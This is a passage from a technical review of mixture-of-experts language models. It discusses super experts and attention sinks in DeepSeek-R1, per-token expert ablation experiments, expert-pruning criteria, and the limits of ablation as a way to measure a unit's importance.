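| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

The scores in different rows come from different sets of tasks. In the first row, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. In reasoning mode, the same model could no longer solve competition problems and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Removing random experts from the same layers did almost no damage, so the layers the super experts are in don't explain their importance.

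Super experts produce their extreme outputs mainly on the first token of a text. The resulting massive activations make later tokens direct much of their attention to that token, which researchers call an attention sink. Removing the super experts eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90% in most layers. The whole network depends on this attention pattern, so the lost accuracy in mathematics doesn't show that these three experts store mathematical knowledge.

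Ranking experts by frequency ignores the size of their outputs, so pruning by frequency could easily delete a super expert. This may be one reason the largest models scored near zero after such pruning.

### Removing experts for a single token

Pruning removes an expert for all tokens. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked whether usage statistics also predict which expert matters for a particular token. They tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with four statistics: frequency of use, average output length, the variation in that length, and average router weight. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert with the highest value and measured the rise in prediction error, then did the same for the one with the lowest value.

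None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage in any of the five layers tested per model. The router's weight for the specific token did better, but only in the last layer of OLMoE. The tests could have missed weak effects because their confidence intervals were wide.

In OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts in one layer usually did little harm. In the early and middle layers, it raised average loss by less than 0.083 nats and perplexity by less than 9%. In the last layer, it raised loss by 0.431 nats and perplexity by 54%. A per-input count of up to 8 in an early or middle layer can therefore greatly overstate how many of that layer's experts a typical prediction needs.

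Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because early layers are so redundant that most ways of choosing experts are interchangeable. Lasby and colleagues' results contradict this for heavier pruning, since pruning by frequency scored 1.0% and REAP scored 61.9% on the same model. The experiments differ in that removing experts at one position leaves every other layer intact, and those layers may compensate, whereas pruning affects all layers at once.

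How much a unit appears to matter also depends on how the damage from removing it is measured. Removing the super experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18, an increase of 0.44 nats in average loss, but the model then failed almost every reasoning problem. A small increase in average loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

### Objections to ablation

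Removing a unit, or ablation, can understate its role if another unit takes over. In the layer with two pairs of identical experts, removing any one expert does not hurt performance if the router sends its tokens to the other member of the pair. Removing both members of a pair eliminates a function. Testing the experts one at a time would therefore make all four look unnecessary, although the layer needs two of them.

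*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which scores for individual experts fail completely. In a version with seven experts, four are identical and three are specialists, and each expert receives one of seven equally common inputs. Any of the identical experts can handle all four of the inputs they receive, but each specialist can handle only its own. Keeping one of the identical experts and all three specialists therefore preserves the layer's output exactly.

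A score based on the average squared output over all inputs instead keeps the four copies and deletes every specialist. Frequency and REAP can't distinguish the experts either, because all seven tie on both. The ordinary effective count is 7. The similarity-sensitive count at order 0 is 4, the number of experts needed, but at order 1 it falls to 3.17 because the copies together account for more than half of the use.

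Ablation can also overstate a unit's role by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Some of the damage then comes from the unusual input rather than from the loss of what the unit computes. In the earlier experiment on a language model's dominant channel, for example, deleting the channel did far more damage than replacing it with its average. Removing super experts may do damage in a similar way, since the later layers were trained with an attention sink.

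Researchers can reduce the problem by changing what replaces a removed unit. *MoNE* (2025) substitutes a constant vector for each removed expert, which shows whether the network depends on how that expert's output varies from token to token. It prioritizes removing experts that receive few tokens and whose output varies little. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) redistributes a removed expert's router weight among the others and measures the rise in loss on difficult tokens, which shows whether the other experts can compensate for its removal.

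Retraining the network after removing a unit lets later layers adapt, but it also lets other units learn the missing function. If performance recovers, a network can perform as well without the unit, but the original network may still have used it.
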